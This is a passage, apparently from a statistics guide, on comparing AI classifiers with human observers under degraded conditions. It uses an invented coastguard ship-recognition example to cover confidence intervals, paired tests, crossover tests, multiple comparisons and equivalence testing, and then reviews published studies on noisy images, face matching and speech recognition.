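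The bootstrap doesn't assume that the data follow a particular distribution, but it can't account for variation missing from a small sample. In Arawjo's simulations with up to 100 items, most bootstrap intervals were too narrow, and he strongly advises against using them at that size. Those simulations didn't resample people and images together, but the same caution is reasonable for a test with 20 observers.

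Radiologists have a third option, multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) analysis, because they often ask several doctors to read the same scans. It accounts for variation in both readers and cases, so the results generalise to other readers and cases (Gallas, 2022, *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*).

The best-known version is the Obuchowski–Rockette method. It takes each reader's overall score and estimates how much the readers' scores rise and fall together because they all read the same cases. The *MRMCaov for R User Guide*, which documents software for the method, describes one way to estimate this, called jackknifing, which leaves out one case at a time and recalculates every reader's score. If nearly every reader's score rises when a particular ship is left out, nearly all of them found that ship hard.

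For a single condition, the variance of the human average then comes to

(variance of the observers' scores)/P + (average covariance between two observers' scores)

In fog that is 64/20 + 9 = 12.2, the same total as before. The covariance isn't divided by the number of people, so extra observers can't remove it. For plain accuracy, an analyst can calculate this covariance in a spreadsheet by taking the covariance of two observers' right and wrong answers across the images, dividing by the number of images and averaging over all pairs.

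Hillis (2013), in *A Marginal-Mean ANOVA Approach for Analyzing Multireader Multicase Radiological Imaging Data*, notes that the method's formal derivation covered only studies in which every reader reads every case under every test. A coastguard that splits its images among observers should check that its software allows for split images.

Researchers also combine these methods. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, a study of doctors reading scans with AI help, used Obuchowski–Rockette analysis for measures based on the doctors' confidence ratings and mixed-effects models for accuracy.

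The FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical performance is nonbinding, so device makers can use other methods that meet the legal requirements. But the agency commonly recommends multi-reader multi-case studies, according to a petition that the American College of Radiology describes in *No Surprises Act Has Little Impact on In-Network Imaging Claims*. The petition asks the FDA to exempt some makers from submitting new devices for review before sale, which would give them more freedom in how they test.

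The coastguard should publish, or at least keep, every observer's answer to every image, whatever method it chooses. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review that combined studies of lung scans, couldn't allow properly for shared readers and cases because none of the original studies reported each reader's answer to each case. It warns that its confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

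### The average person, the best person or a majority vote

So far the human figure has been the average observer's score. This is the right figure if each ship goes to whoever is on watch, but a coastguard that organises the work differently needs a different one.

If the coastguard could send every ship seen in fog to its best observer, that person's accuracy would matter more than the average. But the highest test score overstates that accuracy, because it is partly luck. With an average of 74% and a standard deviation of 8 points, the top scorer of 20 would typically get about 89%, but would probably score about 87% on new fog images of similar difficulty. Luck matters more when observers are closely matched. If all 20 were equally skilled, the top score would still be about 80%. The coastguard should therefore pick its best observer using one set of images and measure her accuracy on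 another. Her confidence interval is then a Wilson interval, because she is a single fixed decision-maker, like the AI.

A majority vote can be much more accurate than the average person or no better at all, depending on whether people make the same mistakes. Suppose 19 observers vote (an odd number avoids ties), and each has a 74% chance of labelling any fog image correctly. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 99% of the time. If instead each observer has a 90% chance of being right on 70 of 100 images and a 37% chance on the other 30, the average observer and the vote both score 74%, because the majority is usually wrong on the 30 harder images.

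The coastguard therefore can't tell from the average alone how well a vote would do. It has to count the votes on each image, which it can do from the answers it already has. The vote gives one label per image, so the Wilson formula again applies for that particular panel. If a different panel will vote each night, the interval also has to allow for chance in who is on the panel.

### One trained model or several training runs

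There is a similar choice of figures for the AI. Training a classifier usually involves randomness, for example in its starting values and the order of its training images, so retraining it on the same data can produce a classifier that makes different mistakes. Arawjo notes that researchers have long complained that papers seldom report this variation.

If the coastguard has bought a finished classifier, the variation between training runs doesn't matter because it will use only that classifier, so the Wilson intervals above are correct. If it wants to know whether a training method will work in fog, or plans to retrain the AI every year, a single training run gives it a sample size of one.

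Suppose five training runs of the classifier score 62%, 55%, 66%, 59% and 63% on the same fog images (these scores are also invented). The analyst can treat the runs as five observers. The average is 61%, the standard deviation is 4.2 points, and the t-interval is ± 5.2 points. Like the observers' ± 3.7 points, this interval leaves out the chance variation that comes from which images were used, and the same methods can add it. Reporting only the 66% run would be the same mistake as reporting only the best observer.

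Some AI systems also give varying answers without any retraining. A language model may label the same image differently a second time, because it generates its words partly at random. Qiu's variance formula has a separate term for this, which shrinks as the model makes more attempts at each problem. Running the AI ten times on each fog image would shrink that term, but it wouldn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the coastguard having only 100 fog images.

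## When do the results show that one is better, and that the better one changes with the conditions?

In fog, the observers lead the AI by 12 points, and a 95% interval for that lead runs from about 2 to 22 points, which excludes zero. The separate intervals for the AI (52.2% to 70.9%) and the observers (70.3% to 77.7%) overlap, but that doesn't mean the lead could easily be chance.

### Why overlap misleads

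Two intervals overlap when the gap between the scores is smaller than the two margins of error added together. Adding the margins would make sense if the AI's score were too low by its full margin and the observers' score too high by theirs, but chance rarely produces both at once. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE(AI)² + SE(observers)²)

In fog the standard errors are 4.9 and 1.8 points, which combine to 5.2. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 10 points. The margin is similar in the other conditions if the observers' scores vary as much there as in fog.

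| Condition | AI's interval | Observers' interval | AI's lead | Interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 88.8–97.8% | 86.3–93.7% | +5 | −0.5 to 10.5 |
| Dusk | 80.2–93.0% | 76.3–83.7% | +8 | 0.7 to 15.3 |
| Rain | 75.6–89.9% | 79.3–86.7% | +1 | −7 to 9 |
| Fog | 52.2–70.9% | 70.3–77.7% | −12 | −22 to −2 |

All four pairs of intervals overlap, but at dusk and in fog the interval for the lead excludes zero. The lead in each of these two conditions is therefore statistically significant at the 5% level, which means that if there were no true difference, the probability of a difference at least this large (the p-value) would be below 0.05.

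Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, showed that checking whether two confidence intervals overlap misses real differences more often than the standard test does, because intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. If the intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant. In an example from Greenland and colleagues, the intervals 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 overlap, but the p-value for the difference is 0.03.

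Experienced researchers make this kind of mistake. *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005) asked 473 published researchers to adjust a chart until they judged two averages to be just significantly different, and many had severe misconceptions. Some published work uses the overlap check safely. *Multisensory integration of stimulus-driven and goal-driven signals during urgent saccadic choices*, a study of eye movements, called two results "decidedly different" only if their intervals didn't overlap at all. This is a strict standard for claiming a difference, but results whose intervals overlap may still differ.

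A reader who has only a chart can use a rule from *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008). If two independent 95% intervals overlap by about half the distance from the average to the end of an interval, the p-value is about 0.05. If they just touch, it is about 0.01. A chart for readers who will look for overlap anyway could show 84% intervals, which best matched a 5% test in the simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values*.

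### Comparing the two image by image

The interval of 2 to 22 points is flawed because it uses the observers' narrower margin, which leaves out most of the random variation due to which images were in the test. It also wrongly treats the AI and the observers as if they had labelled different images.

A paired analysis fixes both problems. For each image, the analyst subtracts the AI's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) from the share of observers who were right. If 18 of 20 observers recognise a ship and so does the AI, the difference is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. If 15 of the 20 recognise the next ship and the AI doesn't, the difference is 0.75 − 0 = +0.75. Over the 100 fog images, these differences average +0.12, the same 12-point lead as before.

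The standard error is the standard deviation of the 100 differences divided by √100. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives the same formula for comparing two language models. For the coastguard, it covers chance in the images but only for these 20 observers. To generalise to other observers, the analyst has to add the variance that comes from differences in their skill. The total is then

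variance of the difference = variance of the AI's score + variance of the human average − 2 × covariance

The covariance is positive if the observers do better on the images that the AI gets right. In fog the AI's variance is 23.6, and the human average has a variance of 12.2 once chance in the images is included. What pairing does to the interval depends on the covariance:

| Observers' average on images the AI gets right | Observers' average on images the AI gets wrong | Interval for the observers' 12-point lead |
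|---|---|---|
| 89% | 50% | 4 to 20 |
| 81% | 62% | 2 to 22 |
| 74% | 74% | 0.3 to 24 |
| 67% | 86% | −1 to 25 |

In the second row the covariance is 4.5, so the variance is 23.6 + 12.2 − 9 = 26.8 and the standard error is again 5.2. The two faults of the simple calculation happen to cancel. In the last row the AI and the observers do badly on different ships, so pairing widens the interval and the lead is no longer significant. The paired interval is still the right one to report.

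*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) says that pairing two language models' scores on the same questions makes the comparison more precise without extra data, because the scores are probably positively correlated even when the models are unrelated. A positive correlation is less certain between a classifier and a person. Pairing may also help less in bad conditions. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) compared classifiers' scores on clean and degraded versions of the same images. Pairing cut the standard error by about 40% when the degradation was digital, but by less than 10% for the most extreme recaptured images, where the classifiers' results hardly varied from image to image.

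*FOCUS* (2026), a study of AI for examining brain tissue during surgery, compared the AI with the average of six readers on each case. It then randomly reversed the signs of the case-by-case differences many times to find the range of average differences that chance would produce if neither side were better. This method needs no formula for the standard error, but it accounts only for chance in the cases, not in the choice of six readers. *Docs are ROCs* (2020) criticises the same omission in studies that compare AI with groups of doctors, where intervals for pooled human scores almost always use the number of cases and ignore the number of readers.

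### Does the lead change with the conditions?

The AI leads by a significant 8 points at dusk and a non-significant 5 points in clear weather. These results don't show that dusk favours the AI more than clear weather does, because the difference between the two leads is 3 points, with an interval of about −6 to 12, which includes zero.

*Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (2011) reviewed 513 articles in five leading journals. Of the articles that compared two effects, 79 wrongly inferred a difference because one effect was significant and the other wasn't, while 78 correctly tested the difference itself. Greenland and colleagues calculate how easily this mistake arises. If the AI has the same true lead in two conditions, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting it, there is a 32% chance that only one result will be significant.

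The correct method is to test the interaction, here the change in the AI's lead from one condition to another. For two conditions, the analyst subtracts one lead from the other and combines their standard errors as before. The AI's lead changes by 20 points from dusk to fog, with an interval of about 7.5 to 32.5, so there is good evidence of a change. It changes by 7 points from dusk to rain, with an interval of about −4 to 18, which includes zero.

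These intervals treat the leads as independent, but the same observers labelled the images in every condition. An observer with good eyesight probably does well in all of them, which makes the human averages correlated across conditions. Some of that shared error cancels when the analyst subtracts one lead from another, so intervals that accounted for the correlation would probably be a little narrower.

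A single test can cover all four conditions. Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher (2026), in *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis*, explain one that medical researchers use to see whether a treatment's effect differs between groups of trials. Applied to the ships, it takes the average of the four leads, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and calculates

Q = sum of (lead − average lead)² / SE²

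The weighted average is 2.8 points and Q is 11.0. If the true lead were the same in every condition, a Q this large would occur about 1.2% of the time.

Interaction tests often have a low chance of detecting a real change (low power). Godolphin and colleagues note that researchers sometimes raise the significance threshold from 5% to 10% for this reason, but should agree to do so in advance.

### Testing for a crossover

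An interaction can occur without a crossover. If the AI led by 20 points at dusk and 2 in fog, its lead would differ a lot between the two conditions, but it would still be the better choice in both. To show a crossover, the coastguard needs evidence that the AI is truly ahead in at least one condition and truly behind in another.

Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published a test in 1985 for whether the better decision-maker changes with the conditions. *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine* (2020) describes it as the most widely used test for this purpose. For each condition, the analyst divides the difference between AI and human performance by its standard error and squares the result. The analyst then adds up the squares separately for the conditions where the AI did better and those where the humans did better. The test uses the smaller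 total, because concluding that the better one changes requires good evidence that each did better in some conditions.

In the ship test, clear weather, dusk and rain together give a total of 7.9, and fog gives 5.4. With four conditions, the formula converts the smaller total to a p-value of 0.051. Held (2024) published this formula as software in *Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon*. The same data therefore give strong evidence that the AI's lead changes, but only borderline evidence that it changes sign.

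Testing only dusk and fog gives a p-value of 0.016, which is valid if the coastguard chose those two conditions before seeing any results. If it chose them because they had the largest leads, the p-value is too low. With two conditions, the test requires the leads to be in opposite directions and each more than 1.645 standard errors from zero. This cut-off assumes that the two estimates are independent. *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters* (2024) refers to published tables for correlated estimates, which are needed if the same observers are tested in both conditions.

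The choice of test can also change the conclusion. *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) reanalysed the data from Gail and Simon's original paper. The Gail-Simon test gives a p-value of 0.088 and a newer test gives 0.040, so only the newer one finds a crossover at the 5% level. An analyst should choose the test before looking at the results.

Crossovers are hard to prove with any of these methods. *Nonparametric tests of treatment effect homogeneity for policy-makers* (2024) reports simulations in which tests for a change of sign generally had much less power than tests for any change. If the AI's true leads were +8 at dusk and −12 in fog, a new test of the same size would detect the crossover only about 52% of the time, even if the coastguard had picked those two conditions in advance.

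A Bayesian analysis gives the coastguard the probability that the two leads have opposite signs, which is easier to use. *Probabilistic classification of gene-by-treatment interactions on molecular count phenotypes* estimated this probability for the effects of treatments on different genotypes. It drew many plausible pairs of effects from a fitted model and calculated the share with opposite signs. If the coastguard starts with no preference for any size of lead, the probability that the leads in dusk and fog have opposite signs is about 97%. If it starts by expecting small differences, the probability is lower. Choosing the two most extreme conditions after seeing the results is a problem here too.

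### The choice of scale

Whether the AI's advantage grows or shrinks at dusk depends on how it is measured. The AI is right 95% of the time in clear weather and the observers 90%; at dusk, the figures are 88% and 80%. The AI's lead therefore grows from 5 percentage points to 8. But its odds of being right are 2.1 times the observers' odds in clear weather (95:5 against 90:10) and 1.8 times at dusk (88:12 against 80:20).

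Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained this problem to psychologists who study memory. They measured the percentage of correct answers but wanted to draw conclusions about memory itself, such as how quickly people forget. Equal changes in memory might not produce equal changes in accuracy. Near 100%, a large improvement in memory may add only a percentage point or two. Unless researchers know how accuracy relates to memory, an interaction in accuracy may disappear or reverse in memory.

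A crossover remains after any change of scale that keeps scores in the same order. For example, if the observers score 74% in fog and the AI scores 62%, the observers also have the higher odds of being correct. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) revisits the issue and gives examples of wrong conclusions that attention to this issue can prevent.

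If the coastguard wants to mislabel as few ships as possible, percentage points are the right scale, because an 8-point lead means eight fewer errors per 100 ships and a 5-point lead means five fewer. The choice of scale becomes important if the coastguard wants to claim that dusk "affects people more than the AI", or to predict what will happen in a condition it hasn't tested.

The protection covers only changes of scale, not a switch to a different measure, such as the number of missed smugglers.

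### Finding the crossing point

Testing under four separate conditions can show that whether the AI or the observers do better changes between rain and fog, but not how thick the fog has to be for that to happen. In the test by Geirhos and colleagues, the classifier VGG-16 was 9.4 percentage points more accurate than people when there was no noise, and 31.1 points less accurate at a noise width of 0.1. If both accuracies changed in a straight line between those two levels, they would be equal at a width of about 0.023. Accuracy rarely falls in a straight line, though, so the actual width may be different.

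A better method is to test several levels and fit a curve to each side's scores. Psychologists call such a curve a psychometric function. For a task with two possible answers, a common version is

accuracy = 0.5 + (0.5 − λ) / (1 + e^(s(x − m)))

where x is the fog level, λ is the error rate on very easy images, m is the level at which accuracy has fallen halfway towards guessing, and s is how steeply it falls.

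Suppose a larger invented test uses fog levels from 0 to 10. The AI's curve has λ = 4%, m = 5 and s = 1.2, and the observers' curve has λ = 9%, m = 7 and s = 0.7. The AI leads by about 5 points in clear air, the curves cross at level 3.8, and the observers lead by about 17 points at level 6. By level 8 their lead falls to 12 points because both are approaching pure guessing.

The crossing point needs its own confidence interval. The Johnson–Neyman method can provide one by finding the levels at which the difference between the AI and the observers stops being significant. If the 95% margin of error for the gap between the curves is 3 points at every level, the AI is significantly ahead below level 3.2 and the observers are significantly ahead above level 4.2. The range from 3.2 to 4.2, where neither is significantly ahead, is also a 95% confidence interval for the crossing point.

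With a smaller test and a margin of 6 points, the AI wouldn't be significantly ahead at any level, because its lead never exceeds about 5 points. The observers would be significantly ahead only above about level 4.6. The curves could then cross anywhere below that level, or not at all. Reporting only that they cross at 3.8 would leave out this uncertainty.

All these figures depend on the curves having roughly the right shape. The coastguard should compare the curves with the measured scores, especially near the crossing, and collect more images at those levels if it can. It could also find the interval with the bootstrap, refitting the curves to each redrawn sample.

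### When chance picks the winner

If the AI and the observers were equally accurate in all four conditions, each test would still have a 5% chance of producing a significant difference. With four independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. With the 24 combinations of weather, distance and time of day in a fuller design, it would be 71%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests. Geirhos and colleagues used it for six comparisons of colour and grayscale images. With four conditions, the threshold is 0.0125. The ship test's p-values are 0.020 in fog, 0.031 at dusk, 0.076 in clear weather and 0.81 in rain, so none is significant after the correction.

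Other corrections are less strict. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), which compared AI models with radiologists, used Holm's method, which applies the Bonferroni threshold to the smallest p-value and a looser threshold to each larger one, as long as all the smaller ones pass. *FOCUS* used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, rather than the chance of any false finding. No difference in the ship test is significant under either method.

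Arawjo recommends widening the intervals as well as adjusting the p-values. With the Šidák correction he suggests, the multiplier for four conditions rises from 1.96 to 2.49, and the interval for the observers' lead in fog becomes about −1 to 25 points.

The single test of all four conditions needs no such correction, and its p-value was 0.012. The coastguard therefore has stronger evidence that the AI's lead depends on the weather than it has about which one is better in any particular weather.

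The p-value of 0.020 needs no correction if the coastguard wrote down before the test that it wanted to know who is better in fog, because it is then running only one test. It does need the correction if the coastguard looked at all four conditions and then reported the interesting ones. Sometimes it is better not to test at all. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* had too few cases for each part of the body and each type of scan, so it reported average scores and intervals for these subsets without testing for differences.

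Apparent leads tend to be too large, even after a correction for multiple tests. Suppose the AI and the observers are both truly 80% accurate in some condition, and each measured score has an independent standard error of 4 points. The higher score will average about 82.3%. A coastguard that relies on whichever scored higher in each such condition would therefore expect about 82.3% accuracy but get 80%.

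Measuring the winners again on fresh images solves this, as it does for the best observer. If the coastguard has no images to spare, it can shrink the leads, which means moving each one towards the average lead and moving the less precise ones further. The adjusted lead is

average lead + (lead − average lead) × τ² / (τ² + SE²)

where τ² is the variance of the true leads across conditions. A standard estimate of τ from the ship test is 6.2 points, with an average lead of 1.3. The AI's leads then shrink from 5, 8 and 1 points to 4.4, 6.2 and 1.1, and its deficit in fog shrinks from 12 points to 6.5. Giving the fog images to the observers would raise the expected score by about 1.6 points instead of 3.

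Shrinkage relies on an estimate of how much the true leads vary, and four conditions give only a rough one. It also assumes that the coastguard had no reason to expect fog to differ from the other conditions. If the coastguard already knew that the AI had never trained on foggy images, pulling the fog result towards the others could make the estimate worse.

### Showing that the two are equally good

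In rain the AI leads by 1 point, with an interval of −7 to 9, so it could be several points better or worse than the observers. This result doesn't show that the two are equally good in rain. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) compared how often an AI agreed with pathologists under two conditions. It didn't treat intervals that contained zero as evidence of equivalence, because nobody had decided beforehand how small a difference would count as equivalent.

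Suppose the coastguard decides, before running an equivalence test, that a difference of up to 3 points wouldn't affect its choice. It then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out the AI being more than 3 points worse than the humans and the other to rule out its being more than 3 points better. If both possibilities are ruled out at the 5% level, the AI and the humans are equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −3 and 3.

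In rain, the 90% interval is about −6 to 8 points, so the coastguard can't claim equivalence within 3 points, or even within 5. It could claim equivalence within 8, but that would prove nothing if it chose the margin after seeing the interval. The margin has to be based on what matters in the job, such as how many extra mistakes per month would justify changing the staffing.

If the coastguard wants to replace the observers and only needs to know that the AI isn't much worse, it can run just the first test, called a non-inferiority test. In rain, the data rule out the AI being more than about 6 points worse.

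Showing equivalence within a narrow margin takes a lot of data. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) describes a planned test of whether a program performs similarly enough to human readers to replace them in judging the quality of MRI scans. A pilot study had suggested a difference of about 5 points. The researchers calculated that four readers would have to read at least 640 cases between them to show similarity within the chosen margin.

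The coastguard would need more observers as well as more images. If observers differ in skill as much in rain as they do in fog, the 90% margin with only 20 observers would be nearly 3 points, even with unlimited images. The AI and the observers would then need almost identical scores to pass a 3-point equivalence test.

A large enough test can show both a significant difference and equivalence. If the AI led by 1 point in rain, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 1.8, the lead would almost certainly be real but too small to matter to a coastguard that had set its margin at 3 points.

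## What have such comparisons found?

Real comparisons have found crossovers like the one in the invented ship test, but whether people or AI do better in a given condition has changed over the years. In 2017, people recognised objects in noisy pictures far better than image classifiers did. By 2025, the best classifiers matched or beat people on much stranger distortions. Speech recognition has followed the same pattern, and some recent systems transcribe noisy recordings better than listeners do. The AI's training data also affects the result, and a few studies have tested this directly.

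### Blurred and noisy pictures in 2017

In the noise experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, five people, one of them an author, classified pictures by choosing from 16 kinds of object. Like VGG-16, the neural networks GoogLeNet and AlexNet became much less accurate when the researchers added a little noise. GoogLeNet's accuracy fell from 81.70% to 34.02% and AlexNet's from 70.00% to 19.29%, while people's fell by only about five percentage points. In heavy noise, GoogLeNet and AlexNet classified almost every picture as a bottle.

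People's advantage was less consistent at low contrast. GoogLeNet and AlexNet again lost accuracy faster than people did, but VGG-16 lost it at about the same rate as people. At 1% of the original contrast, people scored at chance (6.25%), while VGG-16 scored 17.5%. So even in 2017, whether people coped better with bad images depended on the network and on what was wrong with the image. The study's error bars show the range from the lowest score to the highest, not a confidence interval.

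None of these networks had trained on noisy pictures. Samuel Dodge and Lina Karam, who were running similar experiments at the time, considered this unfair because people may well have seen distorted pictures before. For *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017), they therefore gave three networks extra training on blurred or noisy images. They also recruited 15 people online to sort photographs of dogs into ten breeds, with no time limit and with example photographs to look at. They dropped one person who scored 8% on clear images, and the other 14 averaged 92.9% on those images. The standard deviation was 5.2 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ± 3 points for the average, counting only the uncertainty from which people took part.

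On clear images, people and networks were about equally accurate. With blur or noise, people were much more accurate, and the extra training narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Blur reduced people's accuracy more than noise did, and the opposite was true for the networks.

The same two researchers then ran a laboratory version with eight people, described in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (Dodge and Karam, 2017). Each picture appeared for a tenth of a second and showed an easily distinguished animal, such as a flamingo or an elephant. Networks with the extra training came close to people at most levels of distortion, but people still did better at the strongest. The gap may have been smaller than in the dog study because people had less time or because the task was easier for the networks. Dodge and Karam suggest that colour alone might identify some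 of these animals.

Both experiments used a shortcut that may have favoured people. Each image appeared first at its strongest distortion, and anyone who labelled it correctly also got credit for all the weaker levels. If they got it wrong, the image came back later with less distortion. Someone guessing blindly among ten breeds would therefore score 10% at the strongest level but 41% at the weakest of the five, after five chances. The networks followed the same procedure, but those without extra training tended to give the same one or two answers to every badly distorted image, so they gained little from repeated chances. The shortcut can't explain people's lead at the strongest level, where people and networks had only one try at each image.

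### Unfamiliar distortions in 2025

Later classifiers trained on enormous collections of pictures from the web, which include plenty of blurred, noisy and badly lit ones. A high score on noisy pictures may then show only that noise is familiar. To test classifiers on something new, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, invented six distortions that hardly ever occur online:

- mosaics, which replace each tile of the picture with another picture of similar colour
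- glitches, which shift strips of the picture sideways
- vertical lines, which redraw the picture in short strokes
- a checkerboard of lighter and darker squares
- geometric shapes scattered over the picture
- stickers, which are small patches cut from other pictures

Each distortion had five strengths. The researchers tested 58 models and 19 students. The students labelled 11,400 images in total, seeing each for 2.5 seconds and then having two seconds to choose one of 16 classes. The table shows some of the scores, averaged over the five strengths. EVA02 is one of the classifiers, and the last column gives the highest score by any model in the paper's main results table.

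| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA02 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Glitches | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 58.2% |
| Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 93.6% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 76.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 40.6% | 53.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people, and their main chart compares the best person with the best model at each distortion strength. Each student saw only two of the distortions, so the "best person" is the best of about six students and may be a different student in each row. Each student also labelled only 300 images per distortion, which gives a margin of error of about 6 points. The scores in the first three rows are therefore too close to show whether the best person or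 the best model did better. In the other three, the best model leads by 18 to 41 points, far more than chance could explain.

The average student is the better comparison for an employer with one model and staff of ordinary ability. EVA02 beat the average student on all six distortions, by about 3 points on mosaics and 42 on geometric shapes. The 3-point lead could easily be due to which students took part.

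The overall scores depend heavily on which distortions the researchers included. The top model, EVA-G, averaged 67.5% across all six distortions, and the best people averaged 55.2%. Without the checkerboard and the geometric shapes, EVA-G would average 56.7% and the best people 56.9%.

People beat every model at the strongest level of vertical lines, but this lead depended on the models' training. One classifier scored 19.4% at that level, then 90.0% after the researchers trained it further on pictures with the same six distortions. The extra training raised its average over all levels of vertical lines from 51.2% to 93.6%, and its average on stickers from 24.6% to 67.4%. The distorted pictures had contained enough information for these higher scores, but the classifier hadn't learned to use it before the extra training.

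The models may also succeed for reasons that wouldn't hold elsewhere. At the strongest level, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and the researchers suspect that some models identify it from the background instead. A ship classifier that relied on the harbour in the background would fail when a ship appeared in a different harbour than usual.

The researchers also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text. Both have long been superseded. GPT-4o averaged 54.1% and Gemini 50.2%, compared with 47.0% for the average student. GPT-4o scored 8 points below the average student on mosaics and 6 below on glitches, but 27 above on the checkerboard. This is another crossover, but between different kinds of distortion rather than different levels of the same kind.

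### Real fog, night and rain

People at sea don't encounter mosaics or checkerboards, so the coastguard needs a study that shows people and current multimodal models the same real photographs taken in fog, at night or in rain. A search found no such study from 2025 or 2026. Agnihotri and colleagues found that scores on artificial fog only weakly predicted scores on real fog, so artificial fog isn't a safe substitute.

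*DistortBench* (2026) comes closest, but its participants and models had to name the distortion in an image rather than the object. Being able to name the distortion matters for routing cases by weather. Three people looked at each of 256 images, and the researchers scored the majority answer where at least two agreed. People identified excessive noise removal 83.3% of the time, while the models averaged 26.2%. People scored only 25.0% on oversaturated colour and 37.5% on one kind of noise.

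These figures are based on very few images per distortion. People's perfect score on blur, for example, was seven correct answers out of seven, which has a Wilson interval of 65% to 100%.

### Faces

Face matching means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. An algorithm gives each pair a similarity score, and its user sets the threshold above which a pair counts as a match. A lower threshold catches more true matches but also accepts more pairs of different people. Researchers therefore often compare people and algorithms over a range of thresholds instead of using a single accuracy figure.

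An early comparison, *Face Recognition Algorithms Surpass Humans* (O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues, 2007), tested 49 students and seven algorithms on 240 pairs of face photographs. One photograph in each pair was lit like a passport photograph, and the other was taken in a less controlled setting, such as a corridor. Three algorithms did better than the students on difficult pairs, and six did better on easy ones.

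The study shows how well people and algorithms perform when the lighting changes, but not whose accuracy the change reduces more, because the students never saw pairs with matching lighting. A related competition tested algorithms on both kinds of pair. With the threshold set to accept one stranger in 1,000, the median algorithm recognised 91% of true matches in controlled lighting and 42% when the lighting varied, though the first test included more algorithms than the second.

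The researchers also varied how long people could look at each pair. Students did no better with unlimited time than with two seconds, but they did worse with half a second. Short viewing times may therefore reduce people's accuracy less than one would expect, at least with faces. A longer look might help people classify the distorted pictures in LAION-C.

In *Comparing Face Recognition Algorithms to Humans on Challenging Tasks*, Phillips, O'Toole and colleagues (2012) used photographs taken indoors and outdoors, with natural changes in hair, expression and clothing. They divided pairs of these photographs into good, moderate and poor groups. Algorithms were more accurate than people in the good and moderate groups, and about equally accurate in the poor group.

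The way the researchers formed the groups partly explains why the AI appears to lose its lead as conditions get worse. They sorted the pairs by similarity scores from a combination of three leading algorithms. The poor group therefore contained the pairs that were hard for algorithms, so algorithms were bound to do badly on it. Sorting the pairs by how often people got them right would have put people at the same disadvantage. The tie in the poor group thus understates how well the algorithms compare with people. The groups also aren't environmental conditions, so the result doesn't show whether a border guard should rely on an algorithm at dusk.

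In *Comparison of Human and Computer Performance Across Face Recognition Experiments*, Phillips and O'Toole (2014) reviewed comparisons made since 2005. They found that algorithms were consistently better than people at matching still photographs of faces seen from the front, while people were better with video and difficult still photographs.

Deep neural networks have since made face recognition much more accurate. According to *Super-recognizers sample visual information of superior computational value for facial recognition* (2025), the networks now at least equal the very best people. That claim is about overall accuracy and doesn't settle who does better with a bad photograph. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) points out that testers have mainly used high-quality images, and that it is unclear how accuracy varies with the type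 and degree of poor quality. Yet the pictures Philadelphia police published when asking the public to identify suspects were often dark, blurred or taken from an angle.

### Speech in noise

Speech recognition programs write out sentences instead of choosing from a fixed set of classes, so researchers usually count the errors in words. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the speaker said. Word accuracy is 100% minus this rate. Researchers describe how noisy a recording is with the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB). At 0 dB, the speech and the noise are equally powerful, and at −10 dB the noise is ten times as powerful as the speech.

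Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, compared native British English listeners with two families of programs, Meta's wav2vec 2.0 and OpenAI's Whisper. They used several levels of two kinds of noise, pub sounds and a steady hiss with the same mix of frequencies as speech. Some speakers wore face masks. Listeners beat every program except the large version of Whisper, which beat them in every condition but pub noise. In pub noise it equalled them, according to the University of Zurich's account of the study, *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*.

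According to the University of Zurich, wav2vec 2.0 was trained on 40 days of recordings, the default version of Whisper on more than 75 years, and the Whisper version that beat the listeners on more than 500 years.

People and Whisper also made different mistakes. Listeners who missed part of a sentence tended to write down a fragment, while Whisper tended to fill the gap with fluent but completely wrong words. A coastguard officer who reads half a distress call knows to ask for the rest, but can't tell from a complete sentence that the position in it is wrong.

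*Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise* (Kim, Chernyak and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from tests of four programs on people speaking a second language. Whisper was at least as accurate as human listeners, but its answers differed substantially from theirs, especially in heavier noise.

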